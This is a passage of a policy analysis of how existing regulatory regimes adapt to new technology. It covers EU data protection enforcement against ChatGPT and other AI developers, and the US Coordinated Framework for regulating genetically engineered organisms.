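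Chatbots are the one area where the law is still easy to change. AI companies have not built their businesses on Section 230 protection for what their models write, and their lawyers mostly assume they don't have it. Congress could exclude that output now with one sentence and upset very few expectations. If it waits, and an appeals court reads the section as broadly as Judge Wilkinson did in Zeran v. America Online, an industry that relies on the protection will lobby against the same change.

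## Broad principles and independent authorities: data protection

On March 30, 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The EU had not yet passed its AI Act, so the authority used the general law on personal data. That law descends from rules that a German state wrote in 1970 for its own mainframe computers.

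### A few large databanks

In the 1960s only governments and big companies could afford computers that held files on large populations. The German state of Hesse was moving its records to a central computing service, and in 1970 its parliament passed the world's first data protection law. The law covered only the state's public bodies. It created a commissioner whom parliament elected and the government could not instruct. Part of the commissioner's job was to watch whether computers were shifting power from parliament to the ministries by giving them information that legislators lacked.

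Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, after a public row over its 1970 census. Nobody could keep a computerised register of people without permission from a new Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions on what the register held and who saw it. This resembled radio licensing, and it made sense while the country had few computers. As computers became cheaper, ordinary payrolls and membership lists were computerised and needed permits too. In 1982, only nine years after passing the law, Sweden limited the requirement to sensitive registers, and in 1998 it replaced the law.

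### From permits to principles

In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature. The treaty sets general principles for anyone who processes personal data by computer. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive made every member state adopt similar principles and set up an authority to enforce them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive and has applied directly across the EU since May 2018.

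The 1995 Directive kept a trace of the permit system by requiring most organisations to notify the authority before they processed data. The GDPR dropped that general duty because it had produced a lot of paperwork but little protection. Companies now judge for themselves whether their processing is lawful and keep records to prove it, and the authority checks afterwards. OpenAI therefore did not have to ask an authority for permission before releasing ChatGPT in Europe.

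The principles have changed little since 1981, but they fit a trained AI model unevenly.

| Principle | What an organisation must do | Difficulty with a model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a stated purpose and avoid incompatible reuse | People wrote forum posts to talk to each other, not to train a chatbot |
| Minimisation | Use no more personal data than the purpose needs | Developers have usually wanted as much text as they could get |
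| Lawful basis | Have one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest | No developer can ask everyone on the web for consent |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and fix errors | A model predicts likely words and can invent facts about real people |
| Access | Tell people what data it holds about them | A model contains no record to look up |
| Erasure | Delete a person's data on request, in certain cases | What the model learned is spread across billions of numbers |

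### Why no minister can instruct the authority

The first big databanks belonged to governments, and an office that took orders from a minister could hardly police the ministry's files. The 1995 Directive therefore required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". German state governments still oversaw the offices that checked private companies, and in 2010 the EU Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach this requirement. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary, which had cut short its commissioner's term by replacing his office with a new one.

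Since 2009 the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights have also guaranteed that an independent authority oversees data protection. Removing the guarantee would take the agreement of every member state, so few regulators apart from central banks have stronger protection. An authority keeps this protection even if it does its job badly. Pierson pointed out that lawmakers sometimes deliberately make an institution hard to change, and the guarantee is a good example.

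### Why the law reached AI so easily

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Processing means almost anything one can do with such information, including collecting and storing it. Neither definition describes a machine, so neither went out of date as the American definition of an autodialler did. To act against a chatbot, an authority only needs to show that the developer used information about people, which is easy when the training text came from the open web. The authority can then demand documents, order changes, ban the processing, or fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

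This is the clearest case of conversion among the regulators here. The FCC had to infer its power over cable television from a vague general clause, whereas the data protection authorities already had explicit powers that applied to AI developers. Their independence also helped, because no minister could stop an authority from acting against a popular new product. However, the law did not have to be adapted far, since the EU finished writing the GDPR in 2016, only six years before ChatGPT's release.

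### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began investigating ChatGPT after a data leak. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the investigation, officials then found that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for using it in training. They also found that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could get unsuitable answers even though the service was meant for people over 13.

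The Garante's president issued the emergency order alone. On April 11 the full board offered to suspend it if OpenAI took nine measures, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had carried out those seven, and the service returned to Italy.

OpenAI published a notice about training and linked to it from the sign-up page. It changed its legal basis for training on users' conversations from its contract with them to legitimate interest, which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. It gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data. It also required new users to enter a date of birth and later chose an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

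OpenAI did not fully meet every demand. The Garante had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, or to delete their data if correction was impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching correction and offered the deletion form. It was also supposed to agree on an information campaign with the Garante, but it bought newspaper space and arranged a press interview without doing so. The Garante objected strongly.

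Blocking ChatGPT also disrupted users' work. In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as more people used tools to get around the block.

### A fine that lasted sixteen months

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media. It found that the company had not reported the leak to the Garante, identified a legal basis before it began training, verified ages or carried out the campaign ordered in 2023, and that it had informed people poorly.

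OpenAI challenged the decision partly on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company's cross-border cases are handled by a single lead authority, that of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. If a company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act on its own. OpenAI had none when it released ChatGPT. It set up an Irish company four days after the leak, and on February 15, 2024, the Irish authority recognised that company as OpenAI's establishment. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier. It referred the infringements it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished.

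In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company gains an EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing infringements, but the judge noted that the EDPB had written that the question arose "mainly" with those. She added that courts would otherwise have to decide whether an infringement had ended, which is part of the merits, to determine which authority was competent. She did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, so no court has decided whether the company broke the law.

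In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) find this unconvincing. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, and if it can't, nobody can. The 72-hour deadline for reporting the leak, for example, passed about a day before OpenAI's Irish company existed. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all those cases by opening an EU office a month before the first fine.

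The judge's rule offers certainty, and other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Dublin. But it also gives companies an obvious way to choose their regulator after the event. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that a single judge made the ruling at first instance and that Italy's highest court could still disagree on appeal.

### Pressure worked better than fines

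The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the annulled fine came from Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision by March 2026.

The same article lists what authorities achieved without fines. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on its models' output. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X, which was training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts. X agreed to stop permanently. The Garante's January 2025 ban on DeepSeek was still in force in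 March 2026.

A company loses customers or data as soon as a ban or a pause begins, while a fine comes years later and the company can appeal it. The Rome judgment did not undo the changes that OpenAI made in 2023. But other developers learn little from a private settlement about what the law requires, so authorities still needed a common view on how the GDPR applies to training.

### When a model counts as anonymous

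The national authorities disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not. Ireland's authority asked the EDPB for a common position that September, and the board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The EDPB rejected the idea that every trained model is anonymous. Training turns text into a large set of numbers, called parameters, that record statistical relationships, and someone can sometimes recover a person's details from them. The EDPB would count a model as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it directly and of obtaining such data by asking it questions were both insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

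The chance must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on text about 10 million people, and testers extract the home addresses of 100 of them. The average risk is 1 in 100,000, but the model still fails because of those 100 people. This standard is hard for chatbots to meet. In a 2023 study that the EDPB cited, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

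To count as anonymous, a model that anyone can download needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can access. If the developer can't document its claim that the model is anonymous, the authority may treat that as an infringement in itself.

### When training is lawful

For a model that isn't anonymous, or for the training itself, the developer needs a lawful basis. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can provide one if the developer passes three tests:

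1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would do. A developer that could get the same result with less personal data fails here.
3. People's own interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's. Authorities look at whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, which depends on things like whether a post was public and what the website had told its users. Extra safeguards can tip the balance, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires.

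The EDPB also considered how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the same company keeps using a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful. A different company that deploys the model should first check how the developer got the data, and in particular whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect its later use.

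A developer could therefore collect data illegally, pay a fine and keep the product, as long as the model reveals nothing about anyone. This is because the law covers personal data, so an authority has no power over a model that contains none. However, the EDPB told authorities that, where proportionate, they could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model. Its opinion leaves most developers with a lot of uncertainty, since nearly every answer depends on the particular case.

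### Harms that involve nobody's data

Because data protection law covers personal data, authorities could act early, but they are also limited in what they can act on. Some of the most serious worries about advanced AI are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and it could do either without using personal data. None of the nine measures that the Garante ordered in 2023 concerned ChatGPT's capabilities. Two dealt with users' ages, and the other seven covered information, legal basis, people's rights over their data and publicity.

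Even within its own field, data protection law assumes that an organisation can find a person's record and change it. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. A company can filter the answer, but this doesn't change the model. Retraining without the person's data would work, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" specific material more cheaply. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with one group of such methods still kept 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the same models at lower numerical precision, a routine way to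 save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

### Slow cases and small budgets

Cross-border cases are slow because the lead authority has to investigate and then consult every other authority concerned. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, noyb complained about how Meta's services obtained consent. In January 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the EDPB's instruction to the Irish authority to investigate a part of the matter it had left out. An EU regulation on procedure adopted in November 2025 generally gives the lead authority 15 months to prepare a decision, but it will apply only from April 2027.

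PPC Land reported that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. It also reported an estimate that European authorities had announced €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, and that about €2.8 billion of this had been annulled by courts or was being contested by companies. Amazon's €746 million fine in Luxembourg was one of the largest to be annulled, in the same month as OpenAI's. The Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the authority had not properly assessed how far the company was at fault.

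According to noyb, Ireland had collected 0.6% of the fines it had issued to large companies. Most of the money is waiting on appeals, so the low figure probably reflects delays more than lost cases, but a company can still treat a distant fine as a manageable cost. The Irish authority also has little money for enforcement. It supervises the European operations of Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, among others, on a 2024 budget of about €28 million, an amount Meta took in as revenue in less than two hours.

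### Pseudonymised data and the Digital Omnibus

Since 2025 the EU's court and legislators have both returned to what counts as personal data. The court's case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, held that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

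In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that coded data of this kind, known as pseudonymised data, is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the SRB held the key, so it had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments. A developer that receives properly coded medical records might therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the hospital that supplied them would still be covered. The ruling is less helpful to a developer that scrapes the web, because people's names are usually still in the text.

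The European Commission went further two months later in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. The Commission proposed writing the recipient-based test into the definition of personal data and stating in the law that AI development can rest on legitimate interest.

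The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, their position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation, and makes it simpler to train AI. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The GDPR therefore remains unchanged for now.

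Both sides dislike the compromise. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says that it opens personal data to AI training and weakens privacy. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that it is a step in entirely the wrong direction because the states have retreated from simplifying the law. The clause on AI training would change less than either side suggests. The EDPB already accepted legitimate interest in 2024, subject to its three tests, so developers would mainly gain certainty.

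Keeping the broad definition matters more, because it made the 2023 order possible and a narrower one would have put some AI developers outside the authorities' reach.

### Which states made them AI supervisors

The AI Act, which applies product-safety methods to AI, lets each state choose the bodies that supervise most AI systems. In 2024 the EDPB recommended the data protection authorities. The Act reserves some sensitive uses, such as AI in policing and border control, for these authorities or equally independent bodies. Laws and government plans from 2025 and early 2026 show that states made different choices for the rest.

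| State | Lead body or bodies | Part for the data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority (government bill) | Main supervisor |
| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate (government plan) | Joint coordinator |
| Malta | Digital innovation authority | Shares supervision |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | One of three supervisors |
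| Ireland | A new AI office to coordinate | One of 15 supervisors |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy regulator (government bill) | Limited role |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency and digital agency | Keeps its GDPR powers but has no general role |

Italy's choice is surprising because the Garante had acted against AI chatbots before any other authority in Europe, and in 2024 it asked for the job. Italy instead chose two agencies that answer to the government. Ministers who want AI to spread quickly may see the Garante as a poor choice because it once forced ChatGPT offline, and they could not restrain it later because it is independent.

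### First responder or privacy office

Supporters of the authorities can point out that they have acted quickly. The Garante acted against Replika, an AI companion app, in February 2023 and later fined its developer €5 million. It has since fined Character.AI €158,000 over its handling of data and the protection of children, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. It also warned Myndoor, which sells a well-being tool for employees. DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente* treats that warning as a sign that the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions is already being enforced. The broad law covered these products while other regulators were still deciding whether they had any power to act.

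Critics answer that an authority with one legal tool will describe every problem in terms of that tool. The danger of an AI companion is that a lonely teenager may come to depend on it, which a privacy notice does little to prevent. False statements about people are closer to defamation than to bad record-keeping. An office founded to protect privacy also has little reason to count what users lose when it blocks a service, such as the Italian programmers' two days of lower output.

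The criticism describes the law fairly, but it is a weaker argument for keeping these authorities out of AI. The alternative in 2023 was no regulator at all, and some of the Garante's measures, such as age checks, helped with problems well beyond privacy. The criticism is a good reason not to make these authorities the only supervisors. Testing how well a model can assist in a cyberattack requires people with technical skills and secret information, and the GDPR gives authorities neither the power to demand such tests nor the money to run them.

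Data protection has adapted better than any other system described so far. The category it regulates, personal data, has stayed useful for decades, and Sweden and then the EU dropped permit and notification requirements when they stopped helping. The first Italian order held up a useful product for only four weeks.

Cross-border enforcement is the weak part of the system. In 1970 the databanks were in the same state as the commissioner, and the EU has kept national authorities at the centre even for companies that serve the whole continent. Hardly anyone could have foreseen in 2016 how many of the largest companies would end up under one small office in Dublin. But the EU adopted an alternative in 2022, when its Digital Services Act put the largest online platforms under the European Commission's direct supervision. It could have given the biggest data protection cases to a central body as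 well. That body would have had to be independent of governments, which the Commission arguably is not, but the EDPB or the EDPS could have done the job. The 2025 regulation instead sets deadlines for the national authorities, so the charge of lock-in holds for cross-border enforcement from about 2022.

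## Relying on existing agencies or writing new law: biotechnology and the debate on timing

Data protection authorities ended up regulating AI without anyone planning it. The US government, by contrast, deliberately relied on existing agencies to regulate genetic engineering, in which scientists change an organism's DNA directly instead of by breeding. In 1986 it decided that this technology, which has uses in farming, food and medicine, needed neither a new law nor a new agency. Some people now recommend the same approach for AI, and biotechnology has forty years of results by which to judge it.

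### Three agencies and their older laws

In 1983 scientists at the University of California got federal permission to spray potato plants with a bacterium they had altered to reduce frost damage. A lawsuit by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin held up the trial until 1987, and members of Congress began discussing a new law. The White House science office responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. Its drafters reasoned that a product's risk depends on what it is and how people use it, not on the laboratory method used to make it. If so, existing laws on pesticides, food, drugs and plant diseases already covered the risks.

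The framework divided products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). It gave none of them new powers. Each could regulate only what its existing laws already covered, so a new product's treatment depended on which old category it most resembled.

| Product | Old category | Agency | Result |
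|---|---|---|---|
| Corn that makes its own insecticide | Pesticide | EPA, with USDA and the FDA | Farmers have grown it since 1996 |
| Soybean that survives weedkiller | Possible plant pest | USDA, with the FDA | Farmers have grown it since 1996 |
| Lawn grass that survives weedkiller | None | None | USDA found in 2011 that its rules did not apply |
| Fast-growing salmon | Animal drug | FDA | The FDA approved it in 2015 |
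| Aquarium fish that glows | Animal drug, in principle | FDA | The FDA chose not to act in 2003 |
| Mosquito with no surviving daughters | Animal drug, then pesticide | USDA, FDA and EPA in turn | Still without full approval in January 2026 |

### Crops as suspected pests

The Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957 let USDA control organisms that damage plants. An engineered soybean does not damage plants, so the act did not clearly cover it. In 1987 USDA's inspection service, APHIS, issued rules that covered plants according to how they were engineered. Most plant engineers used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into their cells. They replaced the tumour genes with the ones they wanted, and the bacterium inserted those instead. Because *Agrobacterium* is a plant pest, APHIS treated the resulting crop as a suspected pest too. The developer needed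 permission for field trials, and from 1993 could petition APHIS to deregulate the plant by showing that it posed no pest risk.

The plant-pest trigger covered nearly every engineered crop for two decades, though it had little to do with how dangerous a crop was. In 2011 Scotts, a lawn-care company, told USDA about a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had taken the DNA from other plants and fired it into the cells on tiny metal particles. Because the company had used no plant pest, USDA replied that the rules did not apply.

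APHIS had regulated an earlier Scotts product, a creeping bentgrass that tolerated the same weedkiller, because it contained DNA from plant pests. In Oregon field trials in 2003, the bentgrass's pollen reached plants 21 kilometres away, and Scotts later paid a $500,000 penalty over its handling of the trials. Yet a company could have planted the bluegrass, which is also wind-pollinated and had the same new trait, without telling APHIS.

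Genome editing, which cuts or rewrites DNA at a chosen point, widened the gap. Such methods may not involve plant pests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*. In 2016 USDA told a Pennsylvania scientist that it would not regulate his edited mushroom, which browns more slowly.

The old category also limited which harms APHIS could consider. Farmers who grow glyphosate-tolerant crops spray more glyphosate, and weeds have evolved resistance to it. In a 2013 case about alfalfa, the Ninth Circuit held that these were not plant-pest harms, so they gave APHIS no power to keep regulating the crop.

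### Animals as drugs

The law that the FDA enforces defines a drug partly as an article intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. In 2009 the agency explained that DNA inserted into an animal fits that description. AquaBounty had opened a file with the FDA in 1995 for Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species, which made them reach market size in about half the usual time. The FDA approved the inserted DNA as an animal drug in November 2015.

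A federal judge upheld the FDA's broad reading of an old definition in 2019. A year later the same judge found that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the fish escaped and met wild salmon, though he left the approval in place. Drug reviewers know how to test whether a substance harms the animal that receives it, but the main risk from an escaped salmon is to other salmon. AquaBounty ran short of money and stopped farming fish in December 2024.

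Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to advise it, found that no other country regulates engineered animals under a drug law (*The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, 2026). The paper also reports that some developers of food animals can use a quicker FDA process, but they must then label live animals they ship as containing an "unapproved drug", which could deter buyers. In 2020 USDA proposed to take over regulation of engineered livestock, but the plan stalled, partly because the two agencies disagreed.

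The commission's staff also compare two products under the same framework. The three agencies took about two years to review a virus-resistant papaya that Hawaiian farmers needed. Oxitec, a British company, applied in 2010 to test mosquitoes whose female offspring die before they can bite. The USDA passed the application to the FDA, which spent years on an environmental assessment before the EPA took over. Brazil began its review in 2011 and allowed commercial sale in 2020.

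Nine years is not fast either, so the hand-offs explain only part of the American delay. The commission favours lighter regulation and picked the two cases to make a point. Still, the contrast fits the rest of the record. The papaya resembled products each agency already knew, while the mosquito, an animal that carries a human disease, matched none of their laws well.

### Sixteen years to rewrite one rule

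Congress broadened USDA's authority in 2000 with the Plant Protection Act. The act added power over noxious weeds, which it defined to include plants that harm crops, public health or the environment. APHIS could have used this power to judge engineered plants by their possible effects, regardless of how they were made. In his *Order re Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge James Donato recounted what happened instead.

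APHIS announced in 2004 that it would revise the rules, and in 2005 the department's inspector general urged it to use its authority over noxious weeds. In 2008 Congress ordered better controls after several engineered crops had spread where they should not have. APHIS proposed a rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another in January 2017, saying that looking at pest risk alone was "not sufficient". The second proposal drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it within ten months.

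The third attempt to revise the rules, called SECURE, became final in May 2020. It exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. For other plants, it made APHIS evaluate the new trait instead of the method used to create it, but it did not include APHIS's authority over noxious weeds.

Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 Judge Donato struck the rule down. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, he found that APHIS had dismissed the risk of weediness without sound analysis, after raising that concern for nearly 15 years, and had failed to address conflicting evidence about the breeding exemption. The agency's earlier drafts had become evidence against its final rule, so each failed attempt made the next one harder to defend. Donato let at least 99 plants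 keep their existing exemptions.

The old rules then took effect again. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* lists the dates on which the agency restarted each process, ending with petitions on March 3, 2025. According to the National Law Review, the agencies had planned to release a revised Coordinated Framework in December 2024 but never did.

In May 2026, USDA asked the public what to do next. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) stated that decades of reviews had found no distinct set of pest risks in engineered plants and microorganisms. One option would be to regulate these organisms under USDA's ordinary pest rules, without a separate system. The Weed Science Society of America objected in its response, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). Citing trade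 and public trust, it asked APHIS to keep the existing rules at least until the office for ordinary pests had a comparable framework.

Meanwhile, developers continue to petition APHIS. On August 28, 2026, the agency deregulated an American chestnut that tolerates the blight that nearly wiped out the species, after its developers had waited more than six years (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). In November, it announced a petition to deregulate a new corn (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

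A better-matched rule was available throughout. Since the 1990s Canada has regulated "plants with novel traits", whatever method produced them, which is close to what the drafters of the American framework said they wanted. The drawback is that conventional breeders in Canada sometimes face a review that their American rivals avoid. But by 2008 APHIS itself preferred to assess traits, including weed risk. Keeping the pest trigger after that looks like lock-in, caused mostly by the procedure for changing a rule.

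### What the old laws did well

Using existing agencies was quick. The first engineered crops reached American farms within ten years of the framework, and by the 2010s they covered more than 90% of the land planted with corn, cotton and soybeans. The agencies already had staff who understood pesticides, crop diseases and food.

The existing agencies made few serious mistakes about the safety of engineered crops. The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no substantiated sign that food from these crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive proof that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did call herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. It is unclear how much credit the regulators deserve for the good record, because the crops may have been safe however they were regulated.

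Split responsibility caused one failure. In 1998 the EPA licensed StarLink, an insect-resistant corn, for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that people might be allergic to the corn's insecticide. But grain elevators mix corn from many farms, and in September 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 foods, though tests found no proof that anyone had had an allergic reaction. Within months the EPA decided never again to license a crop for feed alone, which required no new law.

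The framework therefore worked best for products similar to those its agencies knew. It also left a confusing system that developers dislike. NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* counts more than 15 federal offices and programmes with some role in biotechnology.

### Whether general law copes

Dickinson (2026), a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators usually do harm when they respond to a new technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and traces it through the printing press, cheap magazines and lifts. In his account, lawmakers know too little to write good rules, so the biggest firms, which know much more, help with the drafting and end up with rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in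 a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, using some language from lobbyists.

He would rely on general law, such as negligence, contract, fraud and defamation, which judges can apply to new facts one case at a time. He accepts that new legislation is sometimes needed but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general". This extends the argument about the internet that Easterbrook made against Lessig thirty years ago.

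Biotechnology offers some evidence that general law can provide a remedy when a specialist agency does not. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice from Bayer turned up in the American harvest, and export buyers backed away. USDA investigated for over a year, could not establish how the rice had spread, and punished nobody. Rice farmers sued under ordinary negligence law and won before several juries, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million.

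But the farmers had a measurable loss and a rich defendant, and they sued after the damage. An escaped organism that spreads through wild populations, or a drug-like effect that takes twenty years to show, would not give anyone such a case. Lawsuits are also inadequate for the worst harms people fear from AI, since they can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant.

The Coordinated Framework is also weaker support for Dickinson's position than it first appears. It relied on old statutes, but the 1957 act on plant pests was as specific in its way as a law on AI would be. It covered organisms that injure plants, whereas negligence law covers any careless conduct. A law can cope with new things only if its scope is broad enough, regardless of its age.

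### Acting early and acting late

On the other side, Gary Marchant and others have described since about 2011 a "pacing problem", the widening gap between fast-changing technologies and slow-changing laws. APHIS fits their description, since CRISPR, a cheap method of genome editing, arrived in 2012 while the agency was still reading comments on its 2008 proposal.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why better timing alone won't solve this problem. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive. He advised choosing options that are easy to reverse and watching for errors, because no one can be sure of getting the first decision right.

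In 1986 the American government was at the early stage, with no engineered crop on sale. Relying on existing law looked like the reversible option because it avoided a big new statute that Congress might have regretted. Afterwards, the rule became more entrenched than the technology. Foreign buyers relied on American reviews, developers built their data around the petition process, and by 2026 a scientific society was defending a system whose own managers doubted its premise. These are the coordination effects that Arthur and North described.

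Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that statutes on a particular technology are "sticky", because businesses reorganise around them and then defend them. They point to bills in California and New York that placed the heaviest duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. More and more models will cross such a threshold, whether or not they are dangerous.

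Unlike the United States, which relied on existing agencies, the EU passed a law specifically on genetically modified organisms in 1990. It defined them by how people had altered their genetic material. European farmers have since grown almost no engineered crops except one insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice held that the law also covered gene-edited plants, even those with changes that could have arisen in nature. The EU adopted a streamlined route for gene-edited plants only in 2026, according to *EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026).

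Dickinson and Frazier are therefore right that a dedicated statute can outlast its reasons, in this case for 36 years. But the American rule, which officials based on existing law to avoid a dedicated statute, has lasted three years longer than the European one did and is still in force. Both governments attached legal consequences to the laboratory method, which then changed. That shared choice seems to have mattered more than whether the law was new or old.

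### Guidance that never becomes a rule

Instead of applying an old rule or writing a new one, agencies can rely on guidance, warnings and letters, as the FDA has done with software. The law professor Tim Wu argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that informal warnings suit an industry that is changing too fast for rules.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), Nathan Cortez accepted that guidance can help for a while, but his study of the FDA showed how temporary guidance can become permanent. The agency published a draft policy on medical software in 1987, never finished it, and withdrew it in 2005 without adopting binding rules in its place. A few years later it faced thousands of health apps for phones, and by then developers were used to light regulation and ready to defend it. Cortez thought agencies should be more willing to adopt binding rules for new technologies, and suggested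 putting time limits on the rules if officials were unsure of them.

The FDA's treatment of engineered food is a more favourable example. Since 1992 the agency has invited developers to consult it before selling a new crop. According to NSCEB staff, nearly every engineered plant has gone through this process, so companies regard it as compulsory in practice. In 2001 the FDA proposed making it a legal requirement but later dropped the proposal. Voluntary consultation has worked because food companies and foreign buyers want to see the letter the FDA sends afterwards. A developer that sells directly to the public would have less reason to seek one.

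### Do expiry dates and reviews lead to revision?

Dickinson and Frazier propose three devices for legislators who insist on acting. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a law until, for instance, the agency has staff who can enforce it. A review clause requires a later check on whether the law worked. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will use these devices well, and sunset and review clauses have a mixed record.

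Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs because the reviews took a lot of time and seldom led to the closure of an important agency. Texas kept its system and has abolished around 40 agencies outright.

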